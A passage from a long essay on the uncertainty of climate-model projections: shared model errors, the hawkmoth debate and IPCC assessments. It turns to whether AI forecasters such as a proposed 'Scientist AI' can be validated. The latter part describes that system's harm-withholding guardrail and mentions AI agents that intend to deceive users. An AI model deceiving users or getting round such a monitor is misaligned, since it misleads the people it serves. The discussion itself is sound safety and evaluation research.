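| 50 per cent | 1.56–4.05°C | 0.32–5.25°C |

Moderate doubt hardly changes the 66 per cent range, but it greatly increases the chance of extreme values, which matter most when planning for the worst outcomes. At 50 per cent confidence, the 66 per cent range is not much narrower than the IPCC's earlier range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

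The calculation shows how a chosen confidence level affects the range, but it can't determine what that level should be. That choice is a judgement about physics, and Williamson and Sansom decline to make it for Ψ because they are not physicists. They also say that nobody should use the method on a correlation found by searching, even with low confidence. The centre of the range stays at about 2.8°C in every row, because the Earth's line may differ from the models' in either direction. If all the models share an error in a known direction, as they may in the Pacific, researchers need to move the centre of the range as well as widen it.

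Christopher Bretherton and Caldwell proposed a simpler correction in 2020. It takes the ratio of the variance a constraint explains to the variance it leaves unexplained, and divides it by a factor that the user must again choose by judgement. Halving the ratio lowers a correlation from 0.77 to 0.65, so a perfect measurement would leave 76 per cent of the spread instead of 64 per cent. The method can also combine several constraints while allowing for correlations between them, so ten measures of the same clouds do not count as ten separate findings.

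A more recent Bayesian approach is called Kriging for Climate, after a technique that geologists use to estimate values between measured points. Bayesian methods of this kind use the models' average and spread as a starting estimate, then update it with observations. At the 2026 conference, Hervé Douville described using Kriging for Climate to constrain Arctic warming, humidity over land, the Earth's energy imbalance and the Atlantic overturning circulation.

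A one-variable version shows how this method differs from ordinary line fitting. Suppose the models' values of x average 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and the measured value is 1.0. If the measurement error is also 0.4, the measurement and the models get equal weight, so the best estimate of x is 1.1. With the earlier line, this gives y = 3.2 ± 0.69. Ordinary line fitting leaves out the models' average and gives 3.0 ± 0.89. With the original measurement error of 0.1, the measurement gets most of the weight, and the two methods give almost the same answer.

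This handles poor measurements better, but it relies on the models even more, since they supply the starting estimate as well as the relation between x and y. If they all leave out the same process, the starting estimate is wrong and the update may change it by the wrong amount.

A less ambitious approach is to constrain each process separately and add up the results. Global cloud feedback ranges from −0.36 to 1.17 watts per square metre per degree across CMIP6 models. In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence on individual types of cloud and estimated 0.45 ± 0.33. They gave little weight to emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity. Each smaller constraint has a simpler mechanism to check, and a mistake in one affects only part of the total. But the total is incomplete if a feedback is left out.

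## What if the models share a mistake, and how do assessments allow for it?

Comparing climate models with one another cannot reveal an error that all of them make. Many of the models in CMIP are closely related, although they can look like independent attempts at the same problem because they come from dozens of centres in many countries. Giving each model equal weight, which Williamson and colleagues describe under its usual name of "model democracy", makes most sense if the models are independent.

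### Family trees

In 2011 David Masson and Reto Knutti drew a family tree of climate models, grouping those with the most similar simulated patterns of temperature or rainfall. Models from the same centre ended up close together, as did successive versions of one model and models from different centres that shared an atmospheric component. Knutti, Masson and Andrew Gettelman added the CMIP5 models to the tree in 2013. The new models matched observations better than the older ones, but most were closely tied to their predecessors, and some centres had exchanged code or ideas.

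Borrowing code is sensible because an atmospheric model takes many years to write and a well-tested formula may be better than a new one. Even centres that share no code read the same research, tune to the same satellite records and use grids too coarse to resolve most clouds, so their models can have the same gap. Sanderson and colleagues warned about this kind of error in emergent constraints.

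Suppose each model's error in some projection has a shared part and an individual part. Averaging the models reduces only the individual part:

variance of the average's error = shared variance + individual variance / number of models

If the shared part of the models' errors has a standard deviation of 0.6°C and the individual part 0.8°C, a single model's error has a standard deviation of 1.0°C. Averaging 30 such models reduces this to 0.62°C. A researcher who assumed the models were independent would see a spread of 0.8°C between them, divide by √30, and conclude that the average had a standard error of only 0.15°C. Averaging the 30 models reduces the error only as much as averaging about 2.6 independent ones would, and adding another 30 would barely reduce it further.

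Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that the 24 models of CMIP3 were worth only about eight independent ones, judging by their errors in simulating the present climate. In 2017 Knutti and colleagues proposed weights that allow for such duplication:

weight ∝ exp(−D²/σD²) / (1 + sum over the other models of exp(−S²/σS²))

D is a model's distance from observations, S is its distance from each of the other models, and the two σ values set how strongly the formula penalizes poor performance and similarity. If two models are identical and unlike all the rest, the denominator is 2 for each, so together they count as one. This corrects for near-copies but not for a process missing from every model, because the weights only redistribute trust among existing models.

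### When agreement counts as evidence

Wendy Parker, a philosopher of science, asked in 2011 whether a projection is likely to be true when climate models agree on it. Unanimous agreement would show this if at least one model in the collection were likely to be right about that projection. But CMIP collects whatever models the centres have built, and nobody designed it to cover all the plausible ways the climate might work.

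Agreement could also raise confidence if models were more likely to agree on a true projection than on a false one. Suppose each model projects drier summers with probability 0.8 if summers will become drier and 0.4 if they won't. One model projecting drying doubles the odds of it, and ten independent models that all project it multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. But suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the models share a mistake that makes them all project drying whatever the truth is. The probability that they all agree on drying is then at least 0.2 even if summers won't become drier, so their agreement can't multiply the odds by more than five, however many models agree.

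Parker also considered whether agreement makes the evidence more secure, meaning that it no longer depends on any one model's assumptions. Agreement does this for assumptions that differ between the models, but not for those they share. Parker concluded that none of these arguments showed that agreement among the models of the time made an interesting projection likely to be true or justified much more confidence in it.

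Another philosopher, Elisabeth Lloyd, thinks this undervalues the models because it considers only their agreement. Climate models share a causal core, the physics by which greenhouse gases trap heat, but differ in much of the rest. Laboratory measurements support the core directly, and field and satellite observations support many of the other parts. Lloyd argues that when models with different but separately supported parts all simulate warming, their agreement and the variety of evidence together support the claim that the shared core causes the warming.

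Parker and Lloyd disagree less than they seem to, because Parker asks what agreement among models adds by itself, while Lloyd includes evidence that would count even if there were only one model. That evidence is strong for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, since scientists have measured how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. It is much weaker for a projection of summer rain in one region, which depends on clouds, soils and winds that the models may all represent badly.

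### Two ponds

How much harm can a shared error do if it is very small? Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, answered with a thought experiment about fish. Let x be the number of fish in a pond as a fraction of the most it can hold. An apprentice forecaster predicts that the following week's value will be y:

y = 4x(1 − x)

A demon who knows the true law uses a longer formula. At the strength chosen for the experiment, it simplifies to:

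true value next week = y − 0.02 × y(1 − y)

The two never differ by more than 0.005 over one week, so on a graph the curves almost coincide. Starting both at 0.30 gives:

| Week | Apprentice's model | True law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The apprentice expects the pond to be almost empty by week 10, but it is a third full. The model is chaotic, and its errors double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 can grow to 0.64 in seven weeks.

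Forecasters handle chaos by running an ensemble from many slightly different starting states and reading probabilities off the results, which works if they have the true law. Frigg and colleagues ran 1,024 starting states under both laws and sorted the results into 32 equal intervals. The two sets of probabilities were similar after two and four weeks but hardly overlapped after eight. When the team repeated this from 2,048 different starting points, the apprentice's eight-week probabilities were roughly right in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were about as wrong as in the first experiment. They call this the hawkmoth effect. Thompson and Smith, in *Consequences of the Hawkmoth Effect*, paraphrase it as meaning that one can be arbitrarily close to the correct equations but "still not be close to the correct solutions".

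Even the four-week forecasts, which looked good, were dangerous to bet on. The apprentice opens a casino that sets its payouts from these forecasts, so an event given a probability of 1/10 pays ten times the stake. Nine gamblers, who know nothing the apprentice doesn't, each always bet a tenth of their money on events within one band of probability, such as 1/16 to 1/8. In one run, seven of the nine had at least ten times their starting money after 2,500 rounds. In 2,048 runs in which the casino started with £1 million, it usually went bankrupt within a few rounds and never lasted beyond 40.

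The apprentice can survive by offering worse odds. In the same experiment, the casino stopped losing when it treated every event as at least 20 per cent likely, which capped payouts at five times the stake. These numbers are no longer probabilities, because an event and its opposite might count as 95 and 20 per cent likely, which adds up to more than 100. Frigg and colleagues use the numbers' distance from true probabilities to measure how inadequate the model is, but leave open how planners should use such numbers.

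They use structural stability to argue that the problem is general. A system is structurally stable if a small enough change to its equations changes its trajectories only a little. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale proved that some systems cannot be approximated by structurally stable ones. Based on this and later results, they argue that modellers should have to show that their models are stable before using them for prediction. They acknowledge that no one has rigorously proved that probability forecasts from slightly different models generally diverge.

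### The UK projections of 2009

The target of this argument was a real forecasting project. In 2009 the United Kingdom published UKCP09, a set of climate probabilities for planners on a 25 km grid. It gave, for example, a probability of 0.5 that average summer rainfall in central London would be 20 to 30 per cent lower in 2080 under medium emissions. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth (2013), in *The Myopia of Imperfect Climate Models*, describe how the Met Office produced such figures:

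1. Experts picked out 31 uncertain atmospheric parameters, and the team ran a global model with a simplified ocean 280 times with different values for them. They later added information from 17 runs with a full ocean.
2. A fast statistical substitute, called an emulator, estimated what the model would have produced for settings they had not run.
3. They gave more weight to settings that better reproduced past observations.
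4. They estimated the model's structural error by comparing it with 12 other climate models.
5. A regional model converted the results from a grid of about 300 km to one of 25 km.

The fourth step treats the distance between the Met Office model and other models as a substitute for its distance from the real climate. In the earlier example, this comparison would detect the individual errors of 0.8°C but not the shared error of 0.6°C. The Met Office scientists acknowledged that some errors were common to all models and that their estimate of structural error was probably a lower bound. Frigg and colleagues reply that a lower bound on the uncertainty is not a sound basis for quantitative planning. They worry more that the probability distribution is in the wrong place than that it is too narrow. In a 2015 follow-up, Frigg, Smith and Stainforth add that there is little reason to expect statistical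 processing to correct shared errors when models extrapolate to a new climate.

They also apply the pond example's lesson that nearly correct equations do not guarantee nearly correct forecasts. This criticism is separate from the first. If every model smooths out the Andes and misplaces the storms that bring London its rain, comparing the models won't expose the error, whether or not climate models are structurally stable.

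### What the replies establish

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016) objected in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments* that the argument from the pond to the climate is an analogy, and that most of its claims are overstated. The pond forecasts predict the number of fish in a particular week, so they are more like weather forecasts than climate projections.

The pond example partly supports this objection. After 16 and 32 weeks, the apprentice's probabilities and the true ones became similar again, because both were approaching the pond's long-run statistics. Frigg and colleagues report this but warn that other pairs of models may not behave in the same way, and that a climate under changing forcing has no fixed long-run statistics.

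Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, criticised the mathematics. A model is structurally stable only if *every* sufficiently similar model behaves in essentially the same way, so a single exception is enough to break the guarantee. Chaos is a much stronger property, in which almost every nearby starting state leads somewhere quite different. A model can therefore lack structural stability while nearly all similar models give nearly the same forecast. For example, astronomers predict the solar system well without a guarantee of structural stability. The standard definition requires a law that can run backwards, so it does not apply to the apprentice's model. In that model, values of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84, so a pond at 0.84 could have come from either.

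They also deny that the two pond laws are close. Modellers can add a small amount of any function to a law and still keep the one-week difference small. Some of the resulting models will diverge quickly and others never will, so one example doesn't show how common divergence is. An earlier paper on the pond used a slightly different formula by mistake, and that formula's largest one-week error was 0.04, eight times what the paper reported.

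This last objection is only partly convincing. The simplified form of the true law shows that the correction is small for every possible number of fish, and its slope is small too. The laws are therefore close by most standards, yet their week-by-week forecasts still diverge. But Nabergall and colleagues are right that an example cannot show what errors in real climate models usually do.

They also worry that the argument, if sound, would undermine the basic finding that people are warming the planet as well as forecasts of London's rain in 2080. Attributing past warming to its causes also requires a model, in this case of what would have happened without those causes. Frigg and colleagues say that basic physics and observations establish human-caused warming without such forecasts. The success of Sawyer's simple 1972 calculation partly supports them. Dividing the warming precisely among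 greenhouse gases, aerosols and natural causes is harder without complex models.

Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail and that, if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits its probability forecasts in principle. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, points out that both sides accept that structural error can be a serious problem in some cases. Requiring climate models to be structurally stable would probably rule out most of them. Lam suggests checking instead whether the particular projection a planner needs still holds after plausible changes to the model's equations.

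For global average temperature, the critics of the hawkmoth effect have the better case. The planet's energy budget limits how much the temperature can change, simple and complex models agree, and predictions made decades ago did well. These arguments don't apply to estimating the chance of a given change in rainfall over a 25 km square. Nabergall and colleagues, who are among the critics, call regional projections particularly difficult and say that even the best models are unsuitable for some regional projections that matter to policy. They blame known faults, such as coarsely represented mountains and poor formulas for clouds, rather than arbitrarily small errors that grow. Under either explanation, a water company deciding whether to build a reservoir has the same reason for caution.

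### Adequate for which purpose?

If a model can be good for global temperature and poor for London's rain, it makes little sense to ask whether the whole model deserves trust. In 2009 Parker argued that agreement with observations can confirm only the hypothesis that a climate model is adequate for a stated purpose, not the model itself. One such purpose is estimating global warming by the 2050s to within 0.3°C under a given emissions path.

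Every climate model is false in some respects, so a user learns nothing new from evidence that a model is imperfect. The user needs to know whether a fault affects the answer to their question. A good match with observations helps only if there is a reason to think it bears on that question. CESM2 simulated recent clouds better than its predecessor, but its simulation of the ice age showed that it badly estimated the response to a large change in forcing.

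Parker developed the view in 2020, arguing that a model's adequacy depends not only on how well it represents its target but also on who will use it, with what methods and in what circumstances. A model that takes six months to run is inadequate for a decision due next week, however accurate it is. A simpler model may serve better because its users can run it thousands of times and understand why it produces its results.

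This shows that an argument for trust must state the question, the accuracy the user needs, and the processes that determine the answer, and give evidence that the model handles those processes well enough. For the UK projections, the argument would have to cover rainfall at a 25 km scale as well as global warming. Projections for 2100 would still be just as hard to test.

Thompson and Smith reach a related conclusion in *Escape from model land*, that decision-makers should use the best estimate of the real-world quantity rather than the one that is optimal inside an imperfect model. Someone must then judge how far the two may differ, and large scientific assessments have developed ways to do this.

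### Multiplying the evidence

The 2020 assessment by Sherwood and 24 colleagues, the source of the cloud feedback estimate given earlier, is the most thorough attempt to estimate climate sensitivity without relying on the spread between models. They combined evidence about individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century and ancient climates.

They added up separate estimates of the feedbacks. A warmer planet radiates an extra 3.2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Changes in water vapour and in how temperature varies with height reduce this by 1.15, the loss of snow and ice by 0.30, and clouds by 0.45. This leaves λ at 1.30, the value in the earlier examples, with a standard deviation of 0.44 that comes mostly from clouds. The central estimate of sensitivity is therefore about 3.1°C.

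The team combined the three lines of evidence with Bayes' rule. For each possible sensitivity S, they calculated how probable each body of evidence would be if S were the true value. These probabilities are called likelihoods. If the lines of evidence are independent, the likelihoods multiply:

probability of S given all the evidence ∝ prior × L(feedbacks) × L(historical warming) × L(ancient climates)

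The prior describes how plausible each value is before the evidence is considered. Multiplying it by the likelihood from each line of evidence means that a value has to fit all the evidence reasonably well to remain plausible. The risk is that an error shared by two lines of evidence is counted twice.

The table shows how much this matters in a simplified case where each of the three lines of evidence gives an estimate of 1.3 for λ, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The last column gives the ratio of the likelihoods for sensitivities of 3 and 5°C.

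| Evidence | Standard deviation of λ | Range of sensitivity (one standard deviation of λ either way) | Support for 3°C over 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line only | 0.45 | 2.3–4.7°C | 1.8 to 1 |
| Three lines, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.37 | 2.4–4.3°C | 2.5 to 1 |
| Three independent lines | 0.26 | 2.6–3.8°C | 6.3 to 1 |

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, most of the extra support for 3°C disappears. If they were perfectly correlated, the second and third lines of evidence would add nothing.

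Sherwood and colleagues obtained a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9°C for climate sensitivity in their main calculation. The range widened to at most 2.3 to 4.5°C when they tried other priors and allowed for errors that were hard to quantify. They found values below 2°C difficult to reconcile with any of the three lines of evidence, and the ice age provided strong evidence against values above 4.5°C.

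They judged the lines of evidence to be largely independent. This is plausible, because satellite measurements of clouds, thermometer records and shells from the sea floor have very different faults. But climate models still connect them. The team needed models to correct the historical evidence for the pattern effect, and also drew on them to estimate some cloud feedbacks. If all the models misjudge how low clouds over the eastern Pacific respond to warming, the error affects both lines of evidence. The later corrections by Cooper and colleagues make the ancient-climate evidence depend on such models too.

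The result also depends on the inputs. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis, an independent researcher, repeated the calculation with a different statistical method and many revised inputs, and obtained a median of about 2.2°C with a 66 per cent range of roughly 1.8 to 2.7°C. Most of the reduction came from the revised inputs. The two ranges barely overlap even though they draw on the same kinds of evidence, so each is probably too narrow to cover all the possible errors.

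### How the IPCC treated the hot models

The IPCC's 2013 report allowed for shared errors by giving the models' range a lower probability than their spread suggested. It took the range that covered the middle 90 per cent of CMIP5 models' projections of global temperature and called it only "likely", which in the IPCC's vocabulary means a probability of at least 66 per cent.

That rule would have worked badly for CMIP6. The models' climate sensitivities ran from 1.8 to 5.6°C, with about a fifth above 5°C. Both the top of the range and its centre were now too high. The IPCC's 2021 report therefore estimated sensitivity first, from feedbacks, historical warming, ancient climates and emergent constraints, without counting the models' own sensitivities as direct evidence. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C.

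Two kinds of calculation then turned these estimates into projections of global temperature. Three studies had adjusted the CMIP6 projections according to how well each model reproduced recent warming. The IPCC's authors combined their results with those of an emulator that treats the Earth as two layers, the surface and the deep ocean:

C × (rate of change of T) = F − λT − γ(T − T_deep)

C_deep × (rate of change of T_deep) = γ(T − T_deep)

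C and C_deep are the heat capacities of the two layers, and γ sets how fast heat passes between them. The parameters were chosen to match the assessed sensitivity and transient response. While the deep ocean is still cold and the surface roughly keeps pace with the forcing, the first equation reduces to the formula used earlier to compare old projections, with γ as the heat uptake per degree. In the earlier example, doubled carbon dioxide gave a transient warming of 2.0°C. A hot model with λ at 0.8 instead of 1.3 would give 2.7°C, well above the 2.2°C upper end of the IPCC's likely range.

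The report's best estimate for 2081–2100 was 2.7°C of warming since the late nineteenth century under intermediate emissions, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. Under very high emissions it was 4.4°C, with a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7°C. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, and "virtually certain" means at least 99 per cent.

The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. The 2021 report assigned high confidence to sensitivity being above 2°C, the lower end of its very likely range, but only medium confidence to the upper end, 5°C. The probabilities alone don't show this difference. In terms of the earlier example, likelihood describes the width of the distribution, and confidence partly reflects the risk that the distribution is in the wrong place.

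The assessment still used the hot models. For many regional results, it compared models at a given amount of global warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when each model gets there. A hot model reaches 2°C too early but may still simulate rainfall at that level of warming usefully. The assessment also used high-warming models to illustrate outcomes that are unlikely but would do great damage.

In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and four other climate scientists warned that many researchers were still averaging all the CMIP6 models and so exaggerating future warming. They recommended organising results by warming level, or using only models whose transient response lies within the likely range. Both methods judge models by their adequacy for a particular purpose, since a model that is unsuitable for predicting when warming will reach 2°C may still be suitable for describing the climate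 at that level. The two uses can't be completely separated, because a model's global warming is linked to its regional patterns, as in the tropical Pacific.

### Plans for the next report

Governments agreed on the outline of the IPCC's next report on climate science in early 2025. One chapter will cover emissions scenarios and future global temperature, and others will cover regional projections and abrupt changes. The outline leaves the choice of method to the scientists who write the chapters, so they can follow the 2021 treatment of hot models but don't have to. The IPCC plans to finish the whole cycle of reports in late 2029.

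For this report, CMIP7 has a smaller set of priority experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, which modelling centres can run first. Some of these experiments help separate a model's forcing from its feedbacks, and one simulates the warm period about 127,000 years ago. Models with high climate sensitivity may therefore be tested against an ancient climate earlier than CESM2 was.

CMIP7 also gives priority to runs that use carbon dioxide emissions as input instead of concentrations. The models must then calculate how much of the gas the land and oceans absorb. These runs are closer to the question governments face, but they add uncertainty about the carbon cycle to the temperature projections. If the models share a simplification of soils or forests, the spread between their results will not show how large the resulting error is.

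## What could serve as the same tests for an AI world model?

The proposal for a "Scientist AI" depends heavily on answers that nobody can check in time. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to achieve goals. A Scientist AI would have no goals. One part, the world model, would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its designers want it to speed up research, help people build more capable AI safely, and block harmful actions by other AI systems.

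### What a Scientist AI would output

The Predictor described in the first section is the latest technical version of this idea. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper separates facts from claims in the training data. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter as facts. A web page's claim that a drug works enters as a record that the source made that claim on a certain date. Whether the drug works is treated as an unobserved variable, and the Predictor estimates its probability from all the evidence. A second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements, such as "the drug reaches the lungs", and the system combines the Predictor's probabilities for them into an answer.

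Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail compares the risk of a specified harm with and without the release:

increase in risk = logit(probability of harm if released) − logit(probability of harm if withheld)

Here logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase reaches a threshold, the system withholds the answer. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a release would double the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. The increase is 0.69, so the system should withhold the answer. But if the Predictor estimates the risk after release at 0.15 per cent, the calculated increase is only 0.41 and the system releases the answer. Distinguishing 0.15 from 0.2 per cent by counting outcomes would take tens of thousands of comparable cases.

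The first three questions in the table are adapted from *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues. The fourth follows from the 2026 paper, which classifies intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable.

| Question | When anyone could check the answer |
|---|---|
| Will this spacecraft reach orbit? | Soon after launch |
| Will this policy reduce carbon emissions? | Years later, and only against an estimate of emissions without it |
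| Will this action harm people? | After the action, or never if the guardrail blocks it |
| Does this AI agent intend to deceive its users? | Perhaps never |

The design also assumes that every future event shares a causal mechanism with something in the past. Bengio and colleagues leave empirical validation to future work. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, announced in July 2026 that Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components (LawZero, 2026). None of the research listed on LawZero's website includes scores from a trained Scientist AI. For now the evidence comes from ordinary language models, and it is only indirect evidence about the Predictor because the designers do not plan to build the Predictor from a pretrained language model.

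### Questions that resolve within weeks or months

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the nearest equivalent to scoring weather forecasts. Each round has 500 questions whose answers are still unknown. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people estimate the chances of events such as election results. Software generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts.

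In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, did better, at 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026 they probably had, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Tests for a difference in accuracy between superforecasters and AI systems gave p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to establish a difference, though that does not prove the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. Seventeen systems ranked above the superforecasters in early results on the automatically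 generated questions alone.

The human scores date from 2024, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing steadily improving AI systems with a fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound, and the Institute lists the same problem among its caveats.

People have done better than machines in contests where both answer the same questions at the same time. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports four quarterly contests between a team of its best forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best bots. On a score where zero is a tie, the bots lost by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and only the 8.9-point loss could plausibly be due to chance. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the Pros won again in the first five months of 2026, when 173 bots forecast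 297 questions and ten Pros answered 99 of them.

For trust in long-range answers, the source of a system's skill matters more than its rank. ForecastBench shows participants the market price for each market question, so a system can score well by repeating it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) reanalysed 423,396 market forecasts to find out how much the systems added to the market price. The table uses the benchmark's index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score) after an adjustment for difficulty, and higher scores are better.

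| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 50 |
| The benchmark's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were given, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters came closest, and both did significantly better before that correction. The baseline models cannot search the news, so the table understates what a full system can do without the price. But half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, which means traders considered them nearly settled. There is no heavily traded market on whether an AI agent's plan would cause harm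 in ten years, so a system that relies on prices would lose much of its skill on such questions.

Models also lose skill as their training data goes out of date. The Metaculus review cites a benchmark built from daily news on which models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5 per cent over four years. Giving the models current search results recovered only part of the loss.

### Are the probabilities reliable?

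Most rankings use Brier scores, and an overconfident forecaster can still get a good one, as Ben did in the earlier rain example. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a good score is therefore not enough for anyone who has to weigh the stated probability against the costs of acting on it.

One indication of reliability is how much a simple correction helps. Platt scaling takes a set of forecasts with known outcomes and fits two numbers, a and b:

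logit(corrected probability) = a + b × logit(original probability)

With a = 0 and b = 0.7, a forecast of 95 per cent becomes 89 per cent. In Metaculus's analysis of bots from the first half of 2025, this correction improved the Brier score on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016, about as much as models gained in a year on ForecastBench, although the questions differed. The bots' raw probabilities were therefore noticeably unreliable. For a question that will not resolve in time, a user would have to borrow a and b from short-range questions, much as the seasonal method borrows its slope.

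The Brier score also poorly measures skill at forecasting rare events, and those events matter most to a guardrail. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 50 questions that are close to coin flips and 50 about events with a 5 per cent chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but does no better than chance on the coin flips, and scores 0.125 overall. Another predicts 5 per cent for every rare event but improves its score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and scores about 0.10 overall. Lower scores are better, so the benchmark would rank the second forecaster higher, although the first would make a far better guardrail.

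Hundreds of questions can also depend on a single event. Suppose 100 questions will all resolve "yes" if one party wins an election and "no" otherwise, and the race is even. An honest forecaster says 50 per cent each time and scores 0.25. Ten gamblers each pick a winner and answer every question with certainty. If they split evenly, five of them score a perfect 0 and take the top places, whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking. Climate records have a similar shortage of independent cases.

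### Backtests on past events

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers set a forecast date in the past and ask about events that have since happened, allowing the forecaster only information from before that date. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 such questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, and *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) runs 12 model configurations on 230 past events. These backtests correspond to hindcasts, with the difference that a climate modeller may have tuned the model to the past, while a language model may have read the actual outcome.

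Paleka and colleagues describe three ways in which the answer can leak:

1. **The choice of questions.** In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who is tested on this in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not have been confirmed yet. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one well-known dataset and 10 per cent in another allowed this kind of inference. In a third, generated from news reports, even weak classifiers that exploited shortcuts answered more than 80 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly.
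2. **Search.** Search engines often have the wrong date for a page, and they rank old pages using current knowledge. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.
3. **Training data.** Developers publish a cutoff date after which a model should contain no information, but it is only approximate. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a summit held that month. It might have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

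Asking a model to ignore what it has read does not solve the problem. The Metaculus review cites an experiment in which models told to pretend not to know the outcomes had Brier scores that differed by 52 per cent from those of models that lacked the information. One claim that a system had beaten the human crowd, based on 177 backtested questions, did not hold on a different set of questions, though Paleka and colleagues do not claim to have proved that leaks inflated any particular result.

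A small leak can have a large effect. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leak as a pull from the honest forecast towards the outcome. If w is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1:

reduction in Brier score = honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

Suppose the honest forecast was 30 per cent and the event happened, so the score was 0.49. With w at 0.5, the forecast rises to 65 per cent and the score falls to 0.12, so half of the leak produces about three quarters of the improvement that a full leak would. The formula also implies that leaks artificially improve scores most on surprising events, which users would most like a test to cover.

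The usual check for leaks compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied the same comparison to five leading models, but used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff and split each set into an earlier and a later half. None of the models could have memorised an answer, yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061, because models have more information about the world near their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also proved that no test based only on forecasts and outcomes can distinguish this legitimate advantage from a leak, however many questions it uses.

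Outside information can separate skill from memorised outcomes. Legitimate skill should change gradually with the date of the event, but memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff, so a sudden jump in error there indicates a leak. A second model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes provides another check. If the tested model's error rises by 0.05 across its cutoff and the clean model's error rises by 0.03 over the same dates, the leak accounts for the remaining 0.02. Zhang and Stadie tested these methods on pairs of models after deliberately contaminating one model in each pair, and the methods found the leaks. In commercial models, they found one clear sign of a leak at a cutoff, and no significant leak at the cutoffs of five models that the usual check would have flagged.

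A well-controlled backtest can therefore be informative, but mostly about the last few years. It can't extend back decades because a current model's training data already covers the events of that period.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers could run a longer test by training a model only on text from before a certain date. A model with no text from after 1913 could give probabilities for events of the following decades, and researchers could score them immediately. This would test the model on a changed world, as running a climate model under ice-age conditions does.

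Researchers have built such models, but the tests they report mostly check whether the cutoff worked. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events. One test measures the probability the model assigns to a description of an event and its year. This probability fell for events from around the cutoff onwards, as it should. Another test asks the model to recall the event. Correct answers count as knowledge for events before the cutoff and as a sign of leaked data for later ones. A forecasting test would instead need to give the model credit for assigning a high probability to what happened after the cutoff.

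*Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. It uses yearly chronicles that historians compiled after that date, and measures how improbable each year's account is under the model, relative to a modern model. This measure rose for years after 1840, but it also rose, by a factor of 1.09, for a model whose training data contained the test chronicle. The rise alone therefore can't establish that the training data contains no text from after 1840.

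Both tests measure whether information from later years leaked into the model. They don't check whether the model's probabilities for later events are reliable, which would be the equivalent of comparing a simulated ice age with proxy records.

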